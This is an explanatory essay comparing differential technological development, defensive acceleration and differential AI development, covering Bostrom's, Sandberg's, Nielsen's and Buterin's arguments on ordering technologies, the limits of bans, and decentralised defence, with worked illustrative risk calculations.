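# Differential technological development, defensive acceleration and differential AI development compared

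## Why the order in which technologies arrive can matter

Supporters of differential technological development, defensive acceleration and differential AI development think that a society can do more for its safety by choosing which technologies come first than by speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development (DTD) in *Existential Risks* (2002). This policy would delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc) in *My techno-optimism* (2023), adding that protection should not concentrate power. William MacAskill applied the idea to individual AI capabilities in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), written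 for the research organisation Forethought. He proposed limiting the most dangerous capabilities, permitting ordinary ones and encouraging those that help society handle the risks of AI.

In many cases the danger came first and the remedy followed. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked like ideal industrial chemicals. According to the risk-news site BRINK News, they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, with uses from refrigerants to aerosol propellants. They were also stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. Governments responded with agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and the layer has been recovering for decades. Buterin cites this recovery and the long decline of air pollution since the London smog of 1952, and concludes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, provided that people work at it. With CFCs,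 people had enough time to act between the early warnings and the worst of the harm.

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one). An *existential risk* is extreme on both scales because it would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls short of this because humanity could eventually recover. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by living through them and changing their habits, but nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe without survivors, so protection against it has to come first. The frameworks also cover lesser harms, but developing technologies in the wrong order would do the most harm where the risk is existential.

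### Sorting technologies

Choosing an order requires a way to classify technologies. *Dangerous* technologies raise the chance or scale of harm, either by design, as with biological weapons, or by accident, as with CFC refrigerants. *Protective* technologies reduce harm from other sources. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear example. *Safer substitutes* do the same job as a dangerous technology at lower risk, as when solar panels replace a coal-fired power station.

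The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with protecting, at a given state of technology. *Neutral* technologies leave this balance roughly unchanged. Buterin's example is nuclear power, which improves people's lives and, in his view, favours neither attackers nor defenders.

Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, similarly distinguish risk-increasing technologies from defensive, safety and substitute technologies. They cite low-emission energy as evidence that managing the timing of technologies can work. An earlier working paper, *Differential technology development*, describes this approach as new because it considers how technologies affect one another, whereas efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Under this approach, a modest invention can deserve priority because it reduces the risk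 from another technology.

Many technologies are *dual-use*, meaning they can both protect and harm. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open scientific literature. The virus does not affect humans, but biologists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Nuclear power is also less clearly neutral than Buterin suggests. Bostrom observes that states could in principle use nuclear technology only in reactors, but in practice it is very hard to keep them from building weapons with it.

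It can be hard to tell whether even a device that only blocks attacks raises or lowers risk. Nielsen discusses the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more able, and more likely, to strike first. Nielsen finds it reasonably clear whether most current technologies raise or lower risk. Judging the long-run effects of a new technology is much harder, and Bostrom coined the term DTD for that judgement. Buterin accepts that the classification will be imperfect in borderline cases but denies that this defeats the principle, since people also argue about what counts as freedom without giving up on it.

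A technology also arrives in stages. *Invention* is the first demonstration that it works, *development* is the engineering that makes it reliable and affordable, and *deployment* is getting it to people who use it. A vaccine has to reach people to protect them, but a dangerous pathogen can cause harm without being deployed if it escapes from a laboratory. Buterin criticizes delays in approving covid tests, covid vaccines and malaria vaccines. These had already been invented, and more research would not have removed the delays.

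The relevant comparison is therefore often between different stages of two technologies. Bostrom wants defences against nanotechnology-based weapons to be in use, not just invented, before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers. The frameworks also apply at different stages. Bostrom's definition covers both the pace of development and the spread of finished technologies. Buterin is mostly concerned with building protective tools and getting them to people, while MacAskill would restrict certain AI systems at the training stage.

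### The period of vulnerability

The *period of vulnerability* is the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the deployment of an adequate defence. Bostrom applied the term to mature molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building machines with atomic precision. He thought that a self-replicating robot the size of a bacterium, able to consume the biosphere, would be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it. If so, the robot would probably exist for some years before the defence did.

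A simple calculation shows how the length of the gap matters. The figures are an illustration and do not estimate the risk from any real technology. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives ten years from now and that an adequate defence follows ten years later. In each year of the gap there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, the same every year. The chance of getting safely through one year is 0.98, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the gap is then

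1 − 0.98ⁿ

For ten years this gives 1 − 0.817, or 18.3%. It is a little under 20% because the risk in later years only matters if the earlier years passed safely. The table compares this with the risk under four changes to the timetable.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence deployed | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18.3% |
| Defence three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 17 | 7 years | 13.2% |
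| Danger three years later | Year 13 | Year 20 | 7 years | 13.2% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 9.6% |
| Everything at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 years | 33.2% |

Bringing the defence forward by three years and delaying the danger by three years reduce the chance of harm equally, because each shortens the gap between them by the same amount. If the defence came before the danger, there would be no gap, and the chance of harm would fall to zero.

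Doubling the speed of everything does better than either three-year change. This favours general acceleration, but it also brings the danger forward to year 5. By year 10, people in the faster world have faced the whole 9.6% risk, which has not yet begun on the original timetable. Legislators and treaty negotiators would have half as long to prepare, and they do not necessarily work faster because laboratories do.

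The result for general acceleration also depends on the assumption that risk accumulates with time. Risk might instead accumulate with activity, with each experiment carrying a small chance of disaster. A world working twice as fast would then fit the same number of experiments into a gap half as long, and the total risk would return to 18.3%, as it would under any other uniform change of pace. Shortening the gap by three years at the ordinary pace would still lower it to 13.2%. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the technology. The first better fits a weapon that could be stolen at any time while it exists, and the second better fits research that risks accidents while people are doing it.

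The most serious omission is a danger that strikes only once, as soon as the technology arrives. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but if it had happened, a defence seven years away would have been as useless as one ten years away.

The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom warns that once many parties share a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard, so the risk could well rise as the gap goes on. If it averaged 2% but rose over the ten years, the last years would be the riskiest, and cutting three of them would reduce the total risk by more than the table shows. On the other hand, the calculation treats the defence as perfect from its first day, which is optimistic, as the vaccinated mice show. Bostrom also expects that states with advanced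 nanotechnology might enter an arms race even if they already had effective defences against a limited attack.

Dual-use research can move both dates at once, whereas the table moves one while holding the other fixed. If a programme's discoveries bring both a vaccine and an engineered pathogen forward by three years, the gap between them is as long as before and starts sooner, though a funder who looked only at the vaccine would count the programme as a success.

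### Speeding up or slowing down everything

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of technology. Supporters of *effective accelerationism* (e/acc) hold that people should speed up technological progress in general, because its benefits are enormous and every delay postpones them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a closely related case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), described most of the manifesto as an account of his faith in the net benefit of technology and his aversion to regulation. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

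Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, but Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto. He writes that over the past century, improvements in food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure raised life expectancy by more than both world wars lowered it, and he thinks delaying progress by even a decade would do great harm. He disagrees about the direction of technology. Solar panels became cheap, he argues, because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. The pursuit of profit alone would not have produced technologies in that order. Even if Andreessen is entirely right about the benefits of technology, that is no reason to expect defensive technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against.

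The opposite view is that people should slow all technological progress, since technology is the source of the gravest risks. Bostrom originally offered DTD as an alternative to this position, according to *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. Buterin traces much of the opposition to technology over the past half century to other worries, either that it would harm the environment or that only the rich would benefit. He also cites the 1970s "limits to growth" thesis that growing population and industry would eventually exhaust the Earth's resources.

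A general slowdown delays protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, which is why the half-speed world does worst in the table. It also leaves people exposed to natural hazards for longer. Bostrom gives the example of asteroids. An object a kilometre or more across hits the Earth only about once every half a million years, but a society without rockets could do nothing to stop it. With enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting it.

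Bostrom's more sweeping objection is that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. This follows from his definition, which counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as such a disaster even if everybody survives. The objection is to stopping permanently, so someone who wanted to slow down for twenty years could accept it. They could also argue that institutions need the extra time and that, if risk comes from activity, a slower pace doesn't add to the total risk. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If a slowdown is useful because it gives people time to prepare, some work has to continue at full speed during it, and anyone defending the slowdown has to say which work.

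## Differential technological development: slow the dangerous, speed the protective

Choosing an order for technologies only makes sense if somebody can change the order. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can, in a passage of a few paragraphs that rests on three premises:

1. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, people probably cannot prevent its development.
2. People can influence how fast various technologies develop, and potentially the sequence in which they arrive.
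3. Some technologies reduce the hazards of others.

He concludes that policy should concentrate on the sequence, since a permanent ban on an attractive technology is rarely an option.

The premise about commercial potential describes a world like today's, with many independent powers and limited surveillance. It applies best to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Bostrom thinks that someone would always break a ban on such a technology, but that an imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. For example, a few factories illegally making ozone-destroying chemicals would only slow the ozone layer's recovery somewhat. An imperfect ban might not be enough for robots that can copy themselves in the wild, because a single release by one laboratory could kill everyone.

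Bostrom's conclusion depends on people being able to influence the sequence, but he offers little evidence that they can. He says only that the extent of the influence depends on who "we" are. His conclusion is also in tension with what he says about bans, because commercial demand strong enough to defeat every ban might defeat every delay too. However, a delay only has to last until a defence is ready, and it does some good even if it ends too soon. Speeding up the defence shortens the gap just as well and is easier still, since people working on a vaccine do not need the consent of people working on the pathogen. The strategy could therefore help even where nobody can restrain the dangerous work.

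Bostrom also assumes that people can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones early enough to act on the difference. Later writers stated this assumption and tried to say when it holds.

### What Bostrom wanted first

In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. He wanted to delay biological weapons, and the means of spreading them, for as long as possible. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible".

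He gave special priority to technologies that would reduce many risks at once, including intelligence augmentation, information technology, surveillance and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human one). He admitted in a footnote that these are mixed blessings, because smarter people with bad intentions would be better at carrying them out and dictators could use surveillance. He still thought they were well worth promoting on balance.

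Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He thinks humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever it does. If superintelligence came first, it could advise on policy. It would also greatly speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the gap between the first dangerous replicators and defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. The main exception he allows is that nanotechnology would be a great help if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

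This argument depends on how much each risk would fall if that technology came second. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if it comes first but only 2% if a superintelligence can help with the defences. The chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.98, or 78.4%, with superintelligence first, and 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, with nanotechnology first, so Bostrom's order is safer. Now suppose that the risk from superintelligence would fall from 20% to 10% if it came later, because researchers would have more years to prepare. Putting nanotechnology first then gives 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, and becomes the safer order. Even if humanity must face a danger eventually, it may be better to face it later, because the danger may shrink in the meantime.

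Nielsen doubts the claim about defences because a superintelligence might help the builders of dangerous replicators more than it helps the defenders, which would make the situation worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD, and he wonders whether people classify technologies by the danger they hear most about, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Even so, he is coming to think it at least plausible that protection from other technologies will require superintelligence.

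### The principle from 2002 to 2019

The 2002 definition concerns the *implementation* of technologies and favours those that reduce hazards from other technologies. Bostrom reworded it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and used the new wording again in 2019. The later version concerns *development*, so it covers work at an earlier stage. It gives most weight to technologies that raise or lower existential risk, and it includes protection against natural as well as technological hazards.

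In the book, Bostrom also discusses the common objection that blocking research is futile. Scientists and their supporters often say that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it regardless of what any one policymaker thinks about speculative risks. The more powerful they expect it to be, the surer they are that somebody will want to build it.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that the order in which technologies arrive would matter even if people were bound to develop every technology they could. If a defence cannot come before the threat, shortening the gap between them reduces the time that other countermeasures, or luck, have to hold out. The timing of a dangerous invention also matters, because if civilisation is gradually getting better at handling such inventions, it is safer to meet them later.

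He gives a similar answer to the scientist who reasons that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. The scientist's work must bring the discovery forward at least a little, or it would be a waste of time and money. Even a month could matter if the technology poses a significant risk every month until a defence is in place. At the 2% yearly risk in the earlier illustration, each month of exposure carries about a 1 in 600 chance of catastrophe.

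Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely if technological development continues and the world stays about as weakly governed as it is now. Bostrom widens DTD to cover disasters on this scale as well as existential ones. One of his benchmarks for such devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

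The urn poses a problem for DTD, because nobody can choose which ball to draw if every colour comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and that elastic bands join some of them, so that pulling on one drags others along. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. It would make DTD much easier, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

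Bostrom thinks some advice is fairly obvious even without a map. He says people should not work on biological weapons, forms of geoengineering that would let one individual drastically alter the climate, or laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. A slight fall in the price of nuclear energy would hardly make up for that risk, and Bostrom would ideally like enrichment technology to go backwards. He advises people to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and to push ahead with ways of monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

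By 2019, however, Bostrom saw definite limits to this strategy. DTD can buy time, but it does not by itself solve a lasting vulnerability. A defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or attackers may keep the advantage even when technology is about as advanced as it can get. In the earlier calculation, the gap would then never close, and at a risk of 2% a year the chance of catastrophe passes one half after 35 years. Bostrom thinks restricting technological development has limited promise in such a world, and he looks for a general solution in much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

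### How one technology lowers the risk from another

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Their 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, became the 2024 article *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They define the approach by the relative timing of technologies, so a funder only needs to know that having one technology before another would reduce a specific risk, not whether a technology is good or bad in general.

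An early version, *Differential technology development*, proposed the approach as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised preprint more modestly presents it as one "lens" for finding policy options, which decision-makers then have to assess more broadly. The change is sensible, since a policy that improves the timing of two technologies may still be too expensive or unfair.

Sandberg describes the mechanisms in his own chapter, also titled *Differential technology development*, which draws partly on the joint paper. A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous technology itself. For example, carbon capture reduces emissions from fossil-fuel power stations. Permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make it harder to use a weapon without authorisation.

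A *defensive technology* reduces the danger without changing its source. Sandberg gives the example of car safety features such as seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. His examples of *substitute technologies* include a safer way to vaccinate wild animals. Researchers have proposed vaccines that a virus would carry from one animal to the next. These would protect animal populations cheaply, but an engineered virus that spreads by itself is an obvious hazard. A vaccine delivered without a virus could do this more safely.

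The boundaries are not sharp. Seat belts could just as well count as a safety technology, since manufacturers build them into the car. It is often more useful to ask whose cooperation a protective technology needs. Permissive action links needed the cooperation of the armed forces that held the weapons. Many in the military resented them, adoption lagged for years, and according to Sandberg somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A vaccine needs no cooperation from whoever releases the pathogen, but people have to take it. A substitute has to appeal to the users of the dangerous technology, so its price matters a great deal.

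Sandbrink and colleagues think their approach is practical provided that people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible.

History offers plenty of reasons to doubt that people can anticipate a technology's effects. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether his gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg points out that the censors missed this application even though they were looking for military uses during the Cold War.

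He thinks that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built them. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from what it already does. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that it will eventually be nearly impossible to keep a genome private. And if a technology spreads slowly, people can observe its effects and respond, as they did with cars. Slow spread helps little when a technology causes harm as soon as it arrives, so the most serious cases depend on the other kinds of warning.

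Even a correct prediction helps only if the protective technology is feasible. Sandberg borrows three conditions from research on when technology can solve a social problem. The technology should act directly on the cause of the harm, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and developers should be able to build on an existing technical core. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers does well on all three. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Cryptographers know about the threat in advance and can work on replacements for existing systems. Google and the US National Security Agency are among those trying to have them ready in time.

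A general-purpose technology such as the internet is much harder to classify. It has many indirect effects, some harmful and some protective, and people disagree about how to value them.

### From technology to knowledge

Some of the most useful protection comes from outside technology in the ordinary sense. A treaty can reduce the danger from a weapon, and so can a better understanding of why arms races start. In 2002, Bostrom named peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions as beneficial in almost every scenario. *Differential intellectual progress* extends DTD to all knowledge, prioritising understanding that reduces risk over understanding that increases it. *Differential progress* also includes changes in institutions and values.

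Tomasik (2015), in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, uses the wider idea to argue for different priorities. He worries that fast technological development will produce extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society is ready for them. As a rule of thumb, he thinks advancing technology may do more harm than good, with many exceptions. He thinks advancing social science is probably beneficial, and that the humanities and pure natural sciences can also help but probably achieve less for the same effort.

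Tomasik's proposal addresses Nielsen's concern that DTD assumes the cure for technology is more technology. Nielsen observes that even a neutral advance moves power towards people who understand and control technology, and that supporters of DTD share this tendency with supporters of nearly unrestricted progress. Money for research on institutions would at least go to a different group of people.

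It is harder to tell whether that money would reduce risk. A funder can test whether a mask filters particles, but the benefits of a theory of cooperation may take decades to appear, and a government could use better knowledge of persuasion to prepare its citizens for war. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risk but very little if spent on world peace. His point relied on how little research existed at the time, so it has less force as the field grows, but it still applies when comparing a neglected defence with a cause that already attracts large sums.

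### Evidence that people can change the order

Some protective technologies could plausibly have arrived much earlier. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He also mentions "sleeping beauties", ideas that people knew about long before anyone invested in them, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. These examples suggest that the order in which technologies arrived was partly accidental, but they don't suggest that anyone could have improved it on purpose.

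The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the standard examples of deliberate acceleration. Sandberg estimates they brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more. He considers them poor models because each depended on a race between rival powers and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A vaccine for a disease that does not yet exist is unlikely to attract that kind of effort.

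Solar power is a more encouraging case, and low-emission energy is the main precedent that Sandbrink and colleagues cite. Early supporters worried mostly that fossil fuels would run out, and pollution and climate change became strong motives later. Solar power was initially far too expensive to compete, but people kept working on it. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, a regularity called Swanson's law. After *d* doublings the price is therefore

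starting price × 0.8ᵈ

Ten doublings bring the price down to 10.7% of where it started. Because the price depends on total volume rather than the date, buyers can influence how quickly it falls. If total volume ordinarily doubled every three years, ten doublings would take thirty years. If subsidies increased demand enough for it to double every two years, the price would fall to the same level in twenty.

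This calculation assumes that extra sales cause the fall in price, which Swanson's law does not prove. Cheaper modules also sell better, so some of the causation runs in the other direction. Sandberg lists many possible causes of such curves, including more experienced workers, standard designs and improvements that spill over from similar products. A fall of about this size is fairly typical across industries, and an engineer described the same pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Some of the decline would presumably have happened without any policy, and the curve alone cannot show how much. Still, governments that subsidised solar power were paying for the increase in volume that goes with lower prices, so they probably made modules cheap somewhat sooner.

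Solar power is also an easier case than many that Bostrom had in mind. Climate change builds up over decades, so a substitute that took decades to become competitive can still prevent much of the damage. An engineered pathogen would leave far less time. Unlike a stockpile of protective equipment, solar power also earns money for the people who install it.

Sandberg gives another reason to expect acceleration to be easier than restraint. If twenty groups could each carry out a dangerous project, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is the *unilateralist's curse*: one mistaken group is enough, even if all of them mean well. The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If each of twenty funders independently has only a 5% chance of recognising a project's value, there is a 64% chance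 that at least one pays for it. However, one funder may not have enough money to finish the project, and having twenty funders also raises the chance that someone funds a project that only looks protective.

### Bans that leak

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, he writes, but they are still worth having. He also disputes that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but it plausibly stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. Somebody could reply that these technologies therefore had no large commercial potential, but Nielsen answers that public sentiment helped determine how much potential they had.

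Nielsen adds that a monopoly can hold back the spread of a technology for years. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade.

Sandberg reviews a longer list of restrictions, with mixed results:

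| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational drugs | Bans or heavy restrictions on many drugs | Production and use remain widespread, but scientific research on the drugs fell sharply |
| Advanced encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Largely failed, because code travels easily |
| Nuclear weapons | Controls on materials, processes and key components | General secrets leaked, but access to materials remained difficult |
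| Blinding laser weapons | International protocol, in force from 1998 | Interest appears low, though weapons that dazzle may partly get around it |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | Successful, apparently because few people want it |

He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when decisions and enforcement are centralized. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in small spaces, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

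This record supports Nielsen on the value of partial bans. Nuclear controls have been imperfect but useful for decades, and a delay of decades gives people a long time to build a defence. But bans have worked least well on the small, cheap technologies that worry Bostrom most, and a single breach of those bans could be fatal. His example of laser isotope separation falls between these two cases. The US government has used secrecy orders on patents to keep one such process, SILEX, out of general use. Sandberg reports that secrecy orders appear to have kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work on them, even after officials lifted the orders.

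Restrictions also affect researchers more than criminals, because researchers usually work in the open, obey the law and need funding, whereas criminals have already accepted the risk of punishment. Under drug control laws, for example, research on the restricted drugs declined while illegal production continued. A badly designed ban on a dual-use technology could likewise stop the people who might have developed a defence. Withdrawing public money is milder than a ban but easier to get around. After the United States barred federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private companies and individual states paid for stem cell work instead.

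Rivalry can make even a short delay impossible. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. Their leaders would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have tested the bomb to keep Germany from being the only country to have one.

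### When markets supply safety

Some protective technologies now in use arose without a policy designed to produce them. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and the aircraft never really recovered. Other manufacturers quickly learned from the crashes how to build much safer jets. Nielsen calls this process a *safety loop*. It works best when a product harms its buyers immediately and visibly, because customers then avoid dangerous products and companies compete to make safer ones.

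The loop is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, takes a long time to appear or is difficult to measure. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic, so buyers had good reason to prefer models that used CFCs. Nielsen counts that switch as a case of the market reducing risk. But CFCs also damage the ozone layer, and buyers had much less reason to care about that, since the damage from one refrigerator was tiny and everyone on Earth shared it. Governments had to deal with the problem instead.

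This account helps show where deliberate DTD is needed. A programme to make airliners safer would mostly pay for work that manufacturers already have good reason to do. Protection against a future pandemic is different, because most of the people it would save are not customers of whoever develops it. Existential risks are the extreme case. Other manufacturers and passengers benefited from what was learned from the Comet's failures, but an existential catastrophe may leave no one to learn from it.

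Nielsen thinks societies have begun to replace the missing loops. Lead in petrol, asbestos and CFCs all came into use with little oversight, whereas many new products now have to pass demanding regulatory checks. He suggests that the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970 may partly result from this caution. That is speculative, and he mentions the economist Robert Gordon's rival explanation that inventions as important as the internal combustion engine can only happen once, and that most of them happened before 1970.

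One possible remedy is a tax on activities that create risk for other people, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer safer technologies. Nielsen also suggests using the tax to fund a venture fund that invests in DTD, as some people propose to pay for carbon removal with carbon taxes. A carbon tax works because an official can estimate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits. Setting the rate would be much harder for a laboratory whose research has a small and disputed chance of starting a pandemic.

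## Defensive acceleration: build protection that needs no central authority

A tax on risky research would give whoever decides which research is risky a great deal of power over science. Vitalik Buterin thinks people who worry about dangerous technology accept such arrangements too easily. In *My techno-optimism*, he criticizes plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. He published it in November 2023, the same month that OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board existed to keep the company from taking reckless risks for profit, which Buterin considered a sensible aim. But in his account, a few directors made a major decision using secret information and gave no details of their reasoning until employees threatened to quit en masse.

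Buterin proposes d/acc as a way to reduce danger without relying on a group like this. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He wants technologies to shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without requiring people to hand more power to a central authority.

AI makes Buterin more worried about central authorities. Rulers of large empires could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials, so their opponents could usually find somewhere to hide and regroup. Buterin expects AI to remove this limit by interpreting everything that modern surveillance collects. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that an equally small elite could control a whole country. Robot armies would also replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

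Buterin ran nine small online polls on how to handle highly advanced AI. In every one, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everybody to a ten-year head start for a single company, government or international body, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. People who answer polls by a blockchain founder probably distrust central authority more than most, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

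### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin argues that free government does best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its government to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits some of its survival to clever politics, but much of it to the mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where the communities described in James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* lived outside state control. He contrasts both with the open grassland of the Eurasian steppe, which he calls the opposite of a governance utopia. The sea can also protect a country, and he thinks people flourish most where trade is easy and invasion is hard.

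These are a few hand-picked cases, and others point the other way. North Korea, for example, is also mountainous. A border that is hard to cross protects a dictator from foreign armies just as well as it protects a democracy. Cause and effect are also unclear in Zomia, because Scott argues that many of its people had fled to the hills to escape states in the valleys. The mountains may have sheltered people who already wanted to live without rulers, rather than making a society free.

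Easy defence does not produce freedom on its own, because it also matters who controls the defences. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin writes that he wants defence as in Switzerland and Zomia, not as in medieval feudalism with its lords and castles. A castle made defence easy for the lord who owned it, and he could use it to dominate the peasants outside. Decentralisation therefore has to be a separate requirement.

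He also argues that good defences reduce the need to police people. If laboratories can produce vaccines faster, there is less reason to go after people for spreading a disease, and if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

Groups without a central authority find it especially hard to agree on punishment. Buterin saw this at Gitcoin Grants, where members of the Ethereum community help decide how to divide money between projects. Some Twitter influencers were among the highest earners in the fourth round, and not everyone thought they deserved it. Buterin proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. This single episode illustrates why he would rather build protection than organise a vote on whom to punish. He accepts that this approach has limits, since nobody wants to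 live in a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical and digital kinds. He splits the physical kind by scale, into large-scale protection and biology, and the digital kind by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

**Large-scale physical defence.** Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from the breakdown of supply chains, so he considers resilient infrastructure even more underrated than missile interception. He cites Starlink, a satellite internet service that he calls crucial to keeping Ukraine connected during the war. A Starlink dish connects directly to satellites, so a town that has electricity can stay online after an attack cuts its cables. However, a single company, SpaceX, owns the service and can decide where it works. Solar panels and batteries, which Buterin also recommends,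 fit d/acc better because a household can use them without anyone's permission.

**Biological defence.** Buterin wants to clean the air to prevent disease, as nineteenth-century engineers cleaned water to defeat cholera. His 2025 essay imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have heavy air filtering, and pocket devices detect the new virus after a software update. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months without mandates.

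Whether this could work depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the number starts at 3 and filtering halves it. If the 60% who follow the advice also prevent two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise pass on, their behaviour cuts transmission by a further 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%.

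| | Nobody follows the advice | 60% follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Filtered air | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Only the advice and filtering together bring the reproduction number below 1. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 35,700 cases with the advice alone, 5,800 with filtering alone and 35 with both. Filtering also protects people who ignore the advice, but somebody has to install the filters in millions of buildings before the pandemic starts.

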